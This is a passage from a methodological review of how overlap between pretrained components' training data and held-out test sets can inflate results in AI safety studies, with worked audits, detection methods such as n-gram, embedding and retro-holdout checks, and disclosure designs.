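Removing the twins raised balanced accuracy, which is the average of a classifier's accuracy on each class, by an average of 0.009. If the twins had inflated the scores, removing them should have lowered it. The best classifier scored 0.950 on both versions of the test, and the weakest improved from 0.589 to 0.622.

Vangala and colleagues warn that this stability doesn't show the benchmark is sound, because removing twins leaves different scans of the same patient in place. Of the 201 test scans they could trace to a source with patient identifiers, 192 had another scan of the same patient in the training split.

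The collection's healthy scans also come from a different source than its tumor scans, a problem that removing duplicates can't fix. A simple classifier that received only file information, such as file size and image dimensions, separated tumor from healthy scans with a balanced accuracy of 0.959. ResNet-50, one of the image classifiers, scored 0.967 on the same task. The image classifiers don't receive the file information, but each source may leave traces in the pixels. A classifier could therefore still score high after researchers remove every duplicate, even if it has learned little about tumors.

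An unchanged score doesn't prove that the twins had no effect, because the 460 scans may have been harder than the rest. Vangala and colleagues tried to check this with two other models that they say had not trained on these collections. BiomedCLIP, a model for biomedical images, was 3.5 points more accurate on the 460 scans than on the rest, while the general-purpose CLIP was 10.1 points less accurate, so they discarded the comparison.

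The inflation formula shows how much this uncertainty matters. Suppose a classifier gets 95% right both on the 460 scans and on the rest, but an otherwise identical, unexposed classifier would get only 85% of the 460 right. The inflation is then 0.288 × 10, or 2.9 points, even though removing the 460 scans would leave the measured accuracy at 95%. Vangala and colleagues still think that memorization played little part, because the classifiers relied on areas outside the brain about equally for both groups of scans.

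The twins came from Nickparvar's own splits, not from a borrowed component, but the audit also found an overlap that could mislead teams reusing models. Nickparvar contains 82.9% of the images in SARTAJ, another popular collection. A team that downloads a classifier trained on Nickparvar and tests it on SARTAJ would think it was using outside data, even though most of those images are also in Nickparvar.

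### An encoder with 160 shared radar images

Peng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MMATR-X*, audited an encoder they had built themselves, which is closer to the case of a safety study with a borrowed encoder. They pretrained it on about a million optical and radar images of the Earth's surface, used no labels from any of the tests, and left out the official test splits they could identify.

A search for exact and near copies still found 160 images from the test set of SARDet-100K, a benchmark for detecting objects in radar images. In both collections, these images came from an older aircraft dataset that had duplicates across its training and test splits, so excluding official test splits could not prevent the overlap.

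Removing the 160 images lowered the encoder's detection score by 0.1 points, from 61.1. Its lead over the next best encoder was 3.2 points, so the overlap probably doesn't explain the lead. In a test of 10,000 images, for example, 160 images make up 1.6%. They could add at most 1.6 points to an ordinary average, even if the system would have failed on every one of them without exposure. (The detection score is a more complicated average, so this limit is only approximate.)

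A small change in the overall score can still hide a noticeable effect on the shared images. With the same 10,000 images, a change of 0.1 points would mean that the system scored about six points higher on the 160 than on the rest. It might have done so because those images were easier or because it had already been exposed to them. Some of the 160 may also have copies in the labelled data for the final stage of training, because SARDet-100K inherited the older dataset's faulty splits. If so, the 0.1-point change doesn't measure the effect of the encoder's pretraining alone.

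### From overlap to a wrong conclusion

Overlap biases a study's conclusion only if each premise in this table is true.

| Premise | Studies that test it |
|---|---|
| The component's training data contain material that the study treats as held out | Zhang and colleagues by matching codes; Vangala and colleagues and Peng and colleagues by matching images, although the brain scans involve no borrowed component |
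| The component retained something useful from that material | Evertz and colleagues, by asking models to complete code and commit messages |
| The system does better on the exposed items than an unexposed twin would | Evertz and colleagues, by leaking test items on purpose; Zhang and colleagues and *LessLeak-Bench* only indirectly, since they have no twin |
| The exposed items are numerous enough to change the overall score | Evertz and colleagues with the same experiment; Vangala and colleagues and Peng and colleagues by removing the shared images |
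| The change is large enough to alter the conclusion | Peng and colleagues, by comparing the change with the encoder's lead |

The first row leaves out Evertz and colleagues' review of 72 papers because the review mostly shows that overlap was possible. Their leakage experiment is the only one in the table that includes a matching model not exposed to the test data, but they created the overlap themselves, so the experiment can't show how often overlap occurs in practice. No study in the table tests the whole argument on a component that researchers had actually reused.

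Each premise needs its own evidence. Researchers confirmed overlap in the Skywork data and in the benchmark for translating problems into logical formulas, but saw little or no sign of inflated scores. In AWA1, the ranking of methods changed, but the animals in the test also changed, so the third premise remains uncertain.

The share of borrowed components that lead to a wrong conclusion can be much smaller than the share that are exposed. Suppose 30% of borrowed components are exposed, exposure noticeably changes the score in half of those cases, and the changed score alters the conclusion in a third of those. Then only 5% of borrowed components lead to a wrong conclusion. These numbers are invented, but they show why the 65% in *Chasing Shadows* can't be read as the share of papers with wrong results.

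Class overlap is an exception because it makes a test unsuitable for a claim about new kinds of harm even if the score is not inflated.

### A census that would answer the question

A census of alignment research would start with a list of papers chosen without regard to known overlap, because starting with components already known to be exposed would guarantee a high count. Researchers could take two years of papers from selected conferences, add preprints and company reports that match fixed search terms, and draw a random sample. Reviewers would then keep the papers that reuse a trained model and report a result on held-out data.

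The best unit to count is a component use, meaning one component in one role, tested on one held-out split to support one claim. A paper that builds a detector on a borrowed encoder and compares it with two guard models contains three uses. A count of papers would not show whether one of these components was exposed to the held-out data or all three were. Scorers belong in a separate count because exposure can make their grading more accurate, as it probably does in HarmBench.

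Two people would independently check each use against the component's training data, including the data used to train its base model. The last column gives invented results for 200 uses.

| Result | Evidence required | Uses |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | Training data contain material that the claim requires to be new | 30 |
| Cleared | A search of all the training data finds no such material, or the test items are newer than the component | 90 |
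| Unknown | Neither of these is available | 80 |

A component with undisclosed training data belongs in the last row unless the test items are newer than the component. A component also belongs there if its makers published the fine-tuning data but not the base model's data, and a search of the published data finds none of the test items. If the only evidence of exposure is that the test set was online before the model's cutoff date, the case would also stay in this row rather than count as likely exposure.

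The exposure rate in the census would be between 15% (30/200), if none of the 80 unknown uses involves exposure, and 55% (110/200), if all of them do.

Dropping the unknown uses and reporting 30/120, or 25%, would assume that components with undisclosed data are exposed as often as the others. They might be exposed more often if their makers collect more data and check it less carefully, or less often if makers who publish their data rely more on the public datasets that researchers use for tests.

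More disclosure would narrow the range. Suppose makers let the researchers search the data behind 40 of the unknown uses, and the researchers confirm exposure in 10 and clear the other 30. The totals become 40 confirmed, 120 cleared and 40 unknown, and the range becomes 20% to 40%.

A bigger sample wouldn't narrow the original range of 15% to 55% in the same way. It would reduce only the random error from sampling 200 uses, which is about five points at the lower end and seven at the upper end. Allowing for that error widens the range to roughly 10% to 62%.

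Even this calculation treats the 200 uses as independent, but many papers use the same few models. If 20 of the 30 confirmed uses involved one popular encoder, one developer's choice of training data would account for two thirds of the confirmed cases. The census should therefore also report how many different components are exposed, and group uses of the same component when calculating its margins of error.

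Reviewers should also record the overlap rate for each confirmed use. If only the matching items benefit from exposure, an overlap rate of 2% can't inflate accuracy by more than two percentage points, however well the component memorized them. A rate of 60% could account for most of a detector's apparent success, so studies with rates that high are the ones to rerun first.

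## How to find overlap, and what each check misses

The checks that a census would need also work for a single study. A team can run them before it publishes:

1. List every component and its ancestors. For a reward model, these include its base model and any model that generated or labelled its training data, as ArmoRM did for Skywork.
2. Find the training datasets of every model on the list, and mark the models whose makers don't disclose them.
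3. Compare the names, versions and splits of those datasets with the source of the test data.
4. Search the training text for exact copies of each test item, ignoring capitalization and spacing.
5. Search for near copies, using shared runs of words and then embeddings, which are the vectors that an encoder produces.
6. Read the matches and separate real copies from coincidences. Note whether the training data also include the labels.
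7. Score the system again without the matched test items.

Step 3 takes little effort and can settle the question immediately. In the Baszta audit, for example, the source names alone were enough to identify both PL-Guard test splits. Dataset names can also reveal source overlap. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026) puts a warning next to a rival guard model's score on Aegis-2.0, a public safety benchmark, because that model's training data partly derive from Aegis-2.0. It also doesn't treat the held-out part of WildGuardMix as an independent test of its own guard model, because WildGuardMix was one of that model's training sources.

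### Counting shared runs of words

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words, or sometimes characters. To measure how much of a test item appears in a training text, researchers calculate:

overlap = (n-grams in the test item that also appear in the training text) / (all n-grams in the test item)

Take the test prompt "Explain how to open a locked door without a key" and the training prompt "Tell me how to open a locked car without a key". The test prompt has ten words and therefore eight runs of three words. Four of these also appear in the training prompt ("how to open", "to open a", "open a locked" and "without a key"), so the overlap is 4/8, or 50%. The overlap falls to 1/6, or 17%, for runs of five words and to zero for runs of six.

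The table compares the same test prompt with two more training prompts.

| Training prompt | Overlap, runs of three words | Overlap, runs of five words |
|---|---|---|
| Tell me how to open a locked car without a key | 50% | 17% |
| Explain how to open a bank account without a fee | 38% | 17% |
| I lost my key, so how do I get past a bolted door? | 0% | 0% |

With three-word runs, a 30% cutoff wrongly flags the bank prompt, and a 60% cutoff misses the car prompt. Five-word runs can't separate those two prompts. No cutoff catches the last prompt, although it is a request for the same thing as the test prompt.

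Some teams calculate one rate for a whole test set by dividing the number of matching n-grams in all its items by the total number of n-grams. Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *SafeMCP*, did this for a safety filter that limits which tools an AI agent can use. In each of their three benchmarks, between 0% and 1.45% of the seven-word runs and 0.00% of the 13-word runs appeared in the training data, so they conclude that there is no contamination.

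The rate for the whole set can be low even when a few items are complete copies. It also misses any item shorter than n words. The ten-word prompt about the locked door, for example, could appear word for word in the training data without adding to the 13-word rate.

Wang and colleagues also compared only the test instructions, although they had built part of their training data with tools from ToolEmu and AgentHarm, two of the three benchmarks. Their n-gram search is therefore weak evidence that the filter works with unfamiliar tools. A separate test on Agent-SafetyBench, whose environments were not in the training data, is better evidence. There the filter raised an agent's average safety score from 31.2% to 77.6%.

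### A zero for runs of ten words

*From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* has a more informative audit of its guard model, Tri-Guard, because it plots overlap for runs of words at seven lengths, from one word to 13. It does this for six groups of test material, including harmful tasks and tool descriptions. Short runs often matched, as they would in any two English texts. Overlap fell quickly as the runs got longer, and it was zero in every group for runs of ten and 13 words. The researchers infer that their results reflect generalization rather than memorization.

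The audit found no shared ten-word runs, which is good evidence that no long passage from this material was copied into Tri-Guard's fine-tuning data. It is weaker evidence of generalization because the researchers had GPT-5.4 rewrite the tasks they collected for training, merging short tasks into longer ones and turning jailbreak prompts into tasks that require tools. If a collected task resembled a test task, rewriting would have broken up the shared wording but kept the resemblance. Nothing in the audit suggests that this happened, but a search for ten-word runs couldn't detect it.

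The six groups also leave out the sentences that insert an attack into an ordinary task. These sentences can matter, because all the overlap in HiveTraceGuard-Pro's results on one attack benchmark came from reused attack templates. The search also doesn't cover the earlier training of Tri-Guard's base model, Qwen3.5-9B.

### The HiveTraceGuard-Pro audit

HiveTraceGuard-Pro is a small guard model for Russian and English. Oblakov and colleagues trained it on 464,092 examples and describe their search for overlap in unusual detail, including the parts that failed.

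Before training, the guard model's developers compared candidate examples with four test sets and removed those that matched. Their early rule looked for shared runs of four characters and removed 92% to 96% of the candidates, probably because sequences such as "tion" occur in a large share of texts. They switched to runs of three words, but a strict cutoff still removed too many harmless Russian prompts that covered the same topics as harmful ones. They needed these harmless prompts to teach the model to distinguish, for example, a question about pharmacology from a request for illegal drugs. In the end, some stages removed any example with more than 50% overlap, while the stage that supplied most of the data removed only exact copies of whole messages at least 40 characters long.

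After training, the team searched all 736,803 texts in the training data for test items. To check the search, they planted test items in the data. The search found complete copies with 100% overlap, and copies with a fifth of the text cut off still had at least 70% overlap. The table shows how many test items matched and how the scores changed when the team removed them.

| Test set | Items with a match | Score after removal |
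|---|---|---|
| Russian prompt injections | 27.1% | Recall stayed at 0.999 |
| Aegis-2.0 prompts | 21.3% | F1 stayed at 0.823 without exact copies and fell to 0.809 with the strictest cutoff |
| S-Eval attacks | 10.0% | Recall fell from 0.806 to 0.784 |
| ToxicChat | 3.2% | F1 changed by 0.017 |
| English prompt injections | 0.07% | Not listed |

The team had tried to keep Aegis-2.0 and three other sets out of the training data, but 21.3% of Aegis-2.0's prompts still matched, including 176 substantial word-for-word copies. Oblakov and colleagues don't explain how these got through. The weaker rule would have missed a prompt shorter than 40 characters or one quoted inside a longer message. Without the second search, the team could have reported in good faith that it had decontaminated its data against Aegis-2.0.

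The two prompt injection sets show how badly a word search can fail. They are Russian and English versions of the same 4,417 attacks, and the team had used the repository behind them as a training source. The search matched 27.1% of the Russian versions but only 0.07% of the English ones. Oblakov and colleagues warn that this low figure doesn't make the English set independent of the training data. The planted items couldn't have exposed the weakness because they were all exact or shortened copies. Planting translations and paraphrases too would have shown how many of those the search misses.

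Counting matches without reading them can overstate the overlap. In the team's own Russian test sets, the only exact matches were three two-word greetings. A further search that included items as short as five words found 11 close matches in one of these sets, all stock greetings or filler text.

The stable recall on the Russian attacks is weak reassurance. The guard model missed only four of the 4,417, so even if all four were among the unmatched items, recall on those items would be 99.9%. The unmatched items also come from the same repository as the matched ones, so source overlap remains after the matched ones are removed. Oblakov and colleagues say the 0.999 recall isn't an independent estimate of generalization. The drop on S-Eval is also hard to interpret, because all the matches belonged to one type of attack. Removing that type, which the model caught 99.6% of the time, left a different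 and harder test.

### Embedding search and retraining

An embedding search can catch paraphrases that share few words. Researchers turn every training and test item into a vector, then find the training item closest to each test item. They usually measure closeness by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction.

For *StepGuard*, a guard model that checks the actions of AI agents, researchers ran such a search with the encoder Qwen3-Embedding-8B. The result depends on the cutoff. Only 0.3% of the instructions in ATBench, one of the test benchmarks, had a similarity of at least 0.90 to an instruction in the first training set, but 22.7% reached 0.80. No cutoff separates copies from texts on the same topic. For example, a harmful prompt and a harmless one about the same drug may have a very high similarity despite having opposite labels.

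The researchers therefore added a baseline, the average similarity between each training example and its nearest neighbor in the training set. The baseline was 0.78, compared with 0.74 between the ATBench instructions and their nearest training examples. On average, the test instructions were no closer to the training data than the training examples were to each other. An average can miss a few copies, so the closest pairs need reading as well.

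Descriptions of the agents' tools were much more similar. In R-Judge, another benchmark, 25.1% of the test cases with tool descriptions had a match at 0.90 or above. This could mean that the training data included the benchmark's tools, or just that tools for the same task, such as sending email, usually have similar descriptions.

To find out whether these matches mattered, the researchers removed every training example with a tool whose description had a similarity above 0.90 to a benchmark tool's description. This reduced the first training set from 3,000 to 2,814 examples. They trained a second version of the model from the same starting point. Average F1 over four benchmarks went from 80.9 to 81.1. F1 rose by 4.2 points on one benchmark and fell by 3.6 on another.

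This is stronger evidence than rescoring on a clean subset, because the test items stay the same and only the exposure changes. The researchers reasonably conclude that overlap in tools is unlikely to be the main explanation for the model's performance. The experiment can't rule out a gain of a point or two, since they trained each version only once and individual benchmarks moved by more than that. It also covers only the first stage of training. They trained the final model on another 4,000 examples, and its base model may also have had exposure.

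### Guessing what an encoder was trained on

If a component's makers don't release its training data, a team can only study how the component behaves. One way to do this is membership inference, which means guessing from a model's output whether a given text was in its training data. Xin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Inside the Black Box*, tried this on BERT and three other public encoders under difficult conditions. They built each encoder into a larger model for a task such as classifying news, and used only the larger model's final output.

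Researchers took 30,000 texts from Wikipedia and a book collection, both in the encoders' pretraining data, and 15,000 texts from other datasets. They ran them all through models built on those encoders and trained a small network to tell the two groups apart from the outputs. For classifiers built on BERT, about 77% of the texts the network labelled as pretraining data really were, and it found about 79% of the pretraining texts. Keeping the encoder fixed, as many safety studies do, made little difference.

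Many of the unseen texts were film reviews, so the network may have learned to recognize Wikipedia articles and novels rather than texts that BERT had seen. Xin and colleagues tested this by having GPT-3.5 paraphrase pretraining texts and using the paraphrases as the unseen group. Accuracy was then only 56% to 61% for the three classifiers built on BERT, where guessing gives 50%. It was 83% for two tasks with more detailed outputs, labelling names in a text and answering questions. Even the 83% may be too high, because the network could have relied on formatting. In several published examples, the pretraining text has no capital letters or punctuation and the paraphrase has both.

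The method would be less precise in an ordinary audit than in the experiment, where half of the test texts were pretraining texts. Suppose 50 of a study's 1,000 test prompts were in an encoder's training data. With the error rates for BERT classifiers, the network would correctly flag about 40 of them and wrongly flag about 220 others. The method also needs some texts known to be in the training data, and a safety team using an encoder with undisclosed training data may not have any.

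### Rewording and reasoning models

Rewording the test requires no knowledge of the training data. If scores drop sharply after small changes that don't affect the correct answers, the system may depend on the original wording. But the drop can have other causes, as with the JudgeBench instruction, and a stable score can still be inflated.

Exposure is even harder to detect in reasoning models, which write out a long solution before they answer. In *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) randomly chose half the questions in each of six mathematics and science benchmarks. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, an ordinary chatbot, on a stronger model's solutions to other problems, with or without its solutions to the chosen questions. They then trained some versions further with reinforcement learning on other problems alone. The table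 gives average accuracy and the ROC-AUC of a common detector, which flags questions where the model assigns unusually high probability to its own response.

| Training | Accuracy | Detector's ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Other problems only | 38.4% | – |
| Other problems and test questions | 47.2% | 0.75 |
| Other problems only, then reinforcement learning | 40.5% | – |
| Other problems and test questions, then reinforcement learning | 45.6% | 0.61 |

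Exposure added 8.8 points before reinforcement learning and still added 5.0 afterwards, but it had become much harder to detect. The best of the ten detectors, which needs data similar to the model's training data, fell from 0.89 to 0.80. With more reinforcement learning, several detectors did no better than guessing. Four more passes of ordinary fine-tuning on other problems did not hide the exposure, so longer training alone doesn't explain the drop in detection.

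Wang and colleagues also took four models that could already reason well and gave them a final round of training on only the test questions and their solutions. Average accuracy rose by 2.7 to 11.8 points. Most detectors did about as well as guessing. The detector that had done best before had a ROC-AUC between 0.52 and 0.66, and one that compares each text with slightly altered versions scored between 0.46 and 0.53. Two of the benchmarks have only 30 questions each, so individual results are noisy, but the detectors did poorly on all four models.

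The models had also become more confident on similar questions that were not in this final round. This suggests that they had learned ways of solving such problems, not only particular answers. Such models can also solve reworded versions of the problems, so Wang and colleagues consider minor changes to a benchmark an inadequate remedy.

These experiments didn't include guard models, but some guard models are trained similarly. StepGuard, for example, was fine-tuned on written explanations and then trained with a variant of the same reinforcement learning method. An outsider who found no trace of test items in such a model would learn very little about whether the developer had included them in its fine-tuning data.

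### New twins of old tests

Researchers can measure the effect of exposure with newly written questions, instead of looking for traces of it. *Benchmark Inflation* (2024) describes retro-holdouts, which are new test sets made to be indistinguishable from an older public one. The researchers wrote Retro-Misconceptions to match the part of TruthfulQA about popular misconceptions. The new set passed all four tests they used to check that its questions did not differ noticeably from the old ones. Young's comparison of guard models included no such tests.

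The researchers then tested 20 models on both sets and took the difference in scores as the inflation. They found substantial inflation in each of three models they had also tested for exact recall of benchmark text. This approach doesn't require access to the training data, and it works even if the exposed model leaves no detectable trace. For a borrowed encoder, a team would run its finished detector on both the old and new prompts.

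The more closely the two sets match, the more accurately the difference in scores measures inflation, but sets that pass all four tests can still differ in difficulty. A retro-holdout also can't detect class overlap. If a model has already been exposed to a category, its score rises as much on new prompts from that category as on the old ones, so the two scores don't differ.

Retro-holdouts also go out of date. Retro-Misconceptions is meant for models whose training data end before January 1, 2024. Its questions are now public, so newer models may have trained on them, and a team that reuses a recent component needs a new retro-holdout.

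### What a team can conclude from a clean result

Each check supports a different conclusion when it finds nothing.

| Check that finds nothing | What the team can report | What may still be true |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset names | No disclosed training set is a known source of the test | Copies entered through web pages or under another name |
| Exact text | No test item appears word for word in the data searched | The data contain edited copies |
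| Runs of words | No test item shares a run of the chosen length | The data contain paraphrases, translations or copies of very short items |
| Embeddings | No training item is closer than the chosen cutoff | The encoder failed to place some copies near the originals |
| Retraining without the matches | The matches were not the main reason for the score | They had a small effect, or other overlap mattered |
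| Membership inference | The method found no signal | The component was exposed to any share of the test |
| Rewording | The score doesn't depend much on exact wording | The component learned the test's labels or categories |
| Retro-holdout | Exposure to the old items added little, within the margin of error | The component was trained on the same categories or source |

The searches can show that a component was exposed to the test data, while retraining and retro-holdouts estimate how much that exposure changed the score. If an encoder's training data is undisclosed, a team could use a well-matched new test, find no inflation in the original score, and still have to list the encoder's exposure as unknown.

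## Disclosure and study designs that keep test data unseen

Comparing dataset names works only if the makers of a component publish a list of its training data. Some benchmark maintainers now ask makers for these lists and publish the result next to each model's scores.

### MTEB's zero-shot score

The Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB) is a public leaderboard for text encoders. Its maintainers, Chung, Kerboua and colleagues (2025), in *Maintaining MTEB*, describe a problem with source overlap: some makers train their encoders on the training splits of the same datasets that the benchmark uses for testing. The maintainers encourage makers to declare their training datasets, and from these declarations they calculate a zero-shot score:

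z = 1 − (benchmark datasets the encoder was trained on / all benchmark datasets)

If a benchmark has 40 datasets and a model's developers trained it on two of them, z is 1 − 2/40, or 95%. The encoder e5-mistral-7b-instruct also has a z of 95%, and it does well across MTEB's main English benchmark. Chung and colleagues take this combination as a sign that the model generalizes. Direct training on about 5% of the datasets can't explain high scores on the rest.

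Chung and colleagues acknowledge that the score is coarse. It counts datasets, so training on a dataset's test split lowers z by the same amount as training on its training split. MTEB's form does let makers state which split they used, and its sample entry describes an encoder trained on the test split of ArguAna, a collection of arguments. The score also doesn't account for test items that reached the encoder through web pages or undeclared data. Automatic checks confirm that a maker has filled in the form properly, but not that the answers are true.

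For a safety team, the list of datasets matters more than the percentage. An encoder that scores 95% is a poor choice if the team's test set is among the other 5%, while one that scores 60% may be fine if its makers trained it only on unrelated datasets.

At first, MTEB's leaderboard showed only encoders with a score of 100% or with unknown training data. It therefore hid encoders whose makers admitted any overlap but showed those whose makers disclosed nothing. Users objected that this penalized transparency, and the maintainers replaced the filter with a more detailed display that shows the previously hidden encoders with information about their overlap. The table compares the first filter with two alternatives.

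| What the maker declares | First MTEB filter | Stricter filter | Label on every encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| No overlap | Shown | Shown | 100% |
| Overlap with one of 40 datasets | Hidden | Hidden | 97.5% |
| Nothing | Shown | Hidden | Unknown |

Under the first filter, a maker with one overlapping dataset could get back on the leaderboard by withdrawing the whole declaration. A stricter filter that also hid models whose overlap is unknown would remove that incentive but give the maker a reason to leave the overlapping dataset off the list. With labels, the maker can declare the overlap and stay visible, but this helps only if readers trust a model labelled "unknown" less than one labelled "97.5%".

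### Unknown overlap in video encoders

In *MVEB*, El Assadi, Solomatin and colleagues (2026) use the same score for a benchmark of 23 video tasks. They compare the tasks with the declared training data of 33 models.

| Declared overlap | Models |
|---|---|
| None | 11 |
| One task | 8 |
| Four tasks | 2 |
| Eight tasks | 5 |
| Training data not disclosed in enough detail | 7 |

They mark the last seven models "NA" instead of 100% because they can't certify that these models are new to the tasks. So between 15 and 22 of the 33 models (45% to 67%) overlap with at least one task. The 15 known cases come from only four model families, so a few developers' choices of training data account for all of them.

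Two Qwen3-VL-Embedding models with undisclosed training data rank first and second on the text and video version of the benchmark. The larger one averages 60.9, compared with 56.8 for LCO-Embedding-Omni-7B, whose training data has no declared overlap with the benchmark's datasets. Nobody outside the company can tell how much of that 4.1-point lead, if any, comes from training on them.

A declared overlap of zero applies only to the 23 tasks. The three X-CLIP models have no declared overlap with those tasks, but El Assadi and colleagues also publish results for a wider pool. In that pool, the largest X-CLIP model classified 83.2% of clips correctly on Kinetics-400, a collection of videos of human actions, but only 65.5% on Kinetics-600, a larger version of it. The other two X-CLIP models dropped by 16 and 18 points, while none of the 22 models from other families dropped by more than five.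 Training on Kinetics-400 would produce this pattern. A team that borrows a model therefore has to check for overlap with its own test data, even if the model has a perfect zero-shot score on another benchmark.

### What papers and checklists cover

Readers can compare a component's training data with a study's test data only if the study states which data it held out. In *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026) used a language model to check how well 56,800 papers from five AI conferences document their experiments. They developed the model's instructions on older papers that people had already read. Of the 325 experimental papers among these, all from 2013 to 2016, only 126 (39%) specified how they split their data.

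Across the five conferences, the share of papers that reported how they split their data rose by about 2.2 percentage points a year up to 2018, but by only 0.4 points a year from 2019 to 2024. The standard for reporting is also low, since a paper can meet it by giving percentages such as 80/10/10, which don't let readers identify the test items.

This study also reuses an existing model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to grade papers. Coakley and colleagues acknowledge that the model's training data almost certainly included many of those papers. When they compared its answers with human labels on 160 randomly chosen papers, it was right about data splits 87.5% of the time.

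Kapoor and Narayanan want researchers to fill in a model info sheet, a template for arguing precisely that a study has no leakage. The template addresses every type of leakage in their survey, but the descriptions of those types don't mention reused models, so researchers have to work out for themselves that an encoder's earlier training can cause leakage.

A broader checklist, *REFORMS* (2023), has a similar gap. Researchers who use it report where their training and evaluation data came from and when it was collected. They also describe every step that turns the raw data into the model's inputs, and explain why each input is legitimate and doesn't cause leakage. A careful reader could apply these items to an encoder, since it transforms the data and its vectors are inputs. But the items don't mention pretrained models, and the team in the invented detector study could truthfully answer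 that it computed the vectors without using any test labels. One more question would close the gap: "What data was each pretrained component trained on, and does that include any of the evaluation data?"

### Six designs compared

Disclosure helps a team find overlap, and study design can limit it. None of the six designs below covers every case.

| Design | What it prevents | Main cost | What it leaves open |
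|---|---|---|---|
| Choose test classes after checking the component | Overlap with known training classes | Fewer classes, which may be unusual | Classes in undisclosed training data |
| Write new prompts | Copies of public test items | Writing, labelling and checking | Familiar categories and sources |
| Collect test data after the component's release | Item overlap with that version | Waiting for enough data | Old prompts that people post again |
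| Keep the test set private | Item overlap with future components | Outsiders can't check the labels | Leaks when somebody runs the test |
| Retrain the component without the held-out data | Exposure in the retrained stages | Computing time and access to the training data | Exposure in any stage left unchanged |
| Repeat the result with a second component | Dependence on one component's exposure | A second set of experiments | Exposure that both components share |

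Xian and colleagues built their image splits by choosing the test classes last, an approach that suits claims about new kinds of harm. If an encoder was trained on labelled prompts about weapons, fraud and self-harm, a team could use stalking as the held-out category. The team has to choose before it looks at any detector's scores, or it may pick categories on which its own method happens to do well.

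*REWARDBENCH 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) shows how much new material a benchmark can realistically include. About 70% of its 1,865 prompts for testing reward models are previously unreleased questions that people typed into a chatbot, collected with their consent.

| Section | Prompts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality, instructions, mathematics and staying on topic | 1,313 | Unreleased questions from chatbot users |
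| Safety | 450 | CoCoNot, an existing dataset |
| Questions with several right answers | 102 | Written for the benchmark |

The benchmark's safety section, which matters most to a safety team, is the one based on public data, CoCoNot. Developers could have trained a reward model on it, although the benchmark's responses are new. The best model compared, a version of Skywork-Reward-V2, scored 96.7% on safety. That score isn't evidence of exposure, because the same model scored 98.4% on staying on topic, where the prompts are new.

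Malik and colleagues also checked their prompts against 20 popular chatbot tests and removed any overlap. This keeps a reward model's score independent of the tests that developers later run on the chatbot. The check doesn't show whether the prompts appear in any reward model's training data. The unreleased questions can also resemble public ones, since they come from the same source as WildChat, which some developers use for training.

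Leading models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original RewardBench, but the drop doesn't measure inflation in the original scores because the new benchmark is also harder. Models usually have to pick one good response out of four instead of two, so guessing gives 25% instead of 50%. Malik and colleagues also deliberately made the questions more difficult.

New prompts also stop being new once they are public. Collecting test data after a component's release avoids this problem for that component, provided the team records the exact version. An online service may change without notice, which makes its release date much less useful. A prompt may also be older than the post that contains it. For example, a jailbreak prompt posted in May 2026 may have been circulating since 2023, so the team should search older collections for the prompts it gathers.

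A private test set stays useful longer than a public one, but only if the people who run it control where the prompts go. Sending prompts to an online guard model gives its provider a copy, which the provider might later use for training. Keeping the test private also prevents outsiders from finding wrong labels. One compromise is to publish a small random sample so others can check its labels, and keep the rest private.

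Retraining gives the most direct evidence but is realistic only for a small guard model or the last stage of an encoder's training. Few safety teams could retrain an 8-billion-parameter base model, and most developers don't release the data needed.

Trying a second component takes much less work, but agreement between two components is easy to overrate. Suppose 30% of encoders have been trained on a particular prompt set. If exposure were independent across encoders, the chance that two randomly chosen encoders are both exposed would be 9%. If makers in the same field copy each other's lists of training data, the chance could be close to 30%. Choosing encoders from different companies is therefore not enough to ensure independent exposure, and HarmBench's two classifiers show that models built on different base models can still share errors when they learn from the same labels.

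Disagreement is also hard to interpret, because the second component may be worse at the task. With reward models, a mismatch in model family can also matter. Malik and colleagues found that training a chatbot can go much worse if the reward model comes from a different model family than the chatbot. If a safety method works with one reward model and fails with another, the cause could be this mismatch rather than the first reward model's exposure to the test data.

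A small team that wants to claim its detector works on new prompts would probably get the most for its effort by using a few hundred prompts written after the encoder's release and adding a second encoder with a different training list. To claim that the detector works on new kinds of harm, the team must also choose the test categories after reading both encoders' training lists.

### NS-Copilot's check of nine models

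*NS-Copilot* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) provides a good example of disclosure by a team that borrowed its components. The team built a system in which language models choose among nine pretrained neural models, each used as a fixed encoder, and write code to analyze a dataset. They tested it on brain recordings from people with Alzheimer's disease, people with Parkinson's disease, and mice doing a memory task.

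The team compared its three datasets with the nine models' training data by accession number, the code an archive assigns to each dataset, because different datasets can have the same name. The numbers need careful reading because they can be nearly identical. One model's training data included ds004582, and the team's Parkinson's dataset is ds004584.

Even a check of accession numbers can miss an overlap, since researchers sometimes release recordings of the same people under several numbers. BrainOmni, one of the nine models, was trained on recordings of one group of children that had been released under nine numbers. Liu and colleagues therefore also looked for other releases of their own patient groups. They found none of their test data in any model's training data.

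Two of the models had been trained on a different set of Parkinson's recordings. That doesn't affect a claim about new patients, but it would matter if the team had claimed that the system works on diseases absent from its encoders' training data.

Liu and colleagues also report that BrainOmni's developers had tested the model on data from 65 of the 88 people in the Alzheimer's dataset. The developers say they kept the dataset out of training, but they could see the test results while designing the model and might have made choices that suited this dataset. Searching the training data wouldn't reveal this. Liu and colleagues conclude that they can't call BrainOmni completely new to the dataset.

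BrainOmni supplied the winning result in some of the Alzheimer's runs, so its partial exposure could affect the system's main score there. Repeating those runs without BrainOmni would show whether the system still beats its rivals. The check also leaves out GPT-5.2, the language model that plans the analysis and writes the code. Its training text may include papers and programs about these public datasets. GPT-5.2-Codex, the closest rival in the Alzheimer's test, may have the same advantage, so that advantage is less likely to explain the system's lead over GPT-5.2-Codex.

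The check takes up about a page. It was possible because the developers of the two models most likely to overlap had published their lists of accession numbers, one with 55 entries and the other with 24.

### A sample statement and its costs

A safety study could report the same kind of information in a short table. The study, the encoder and the numbers here are invented.

| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
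| Component | Lantern-Embed 1.2, released in March 2026; we use it unchanged as the encoder |
| Claim | Our detector recognizes new harmful prompts from the same collection |
| Held-out data | 2,000 prompts; we publish their identifiers |
| Known training sets | 38 labelled datasets listed by the makers; they don't disclose the base model's web text |
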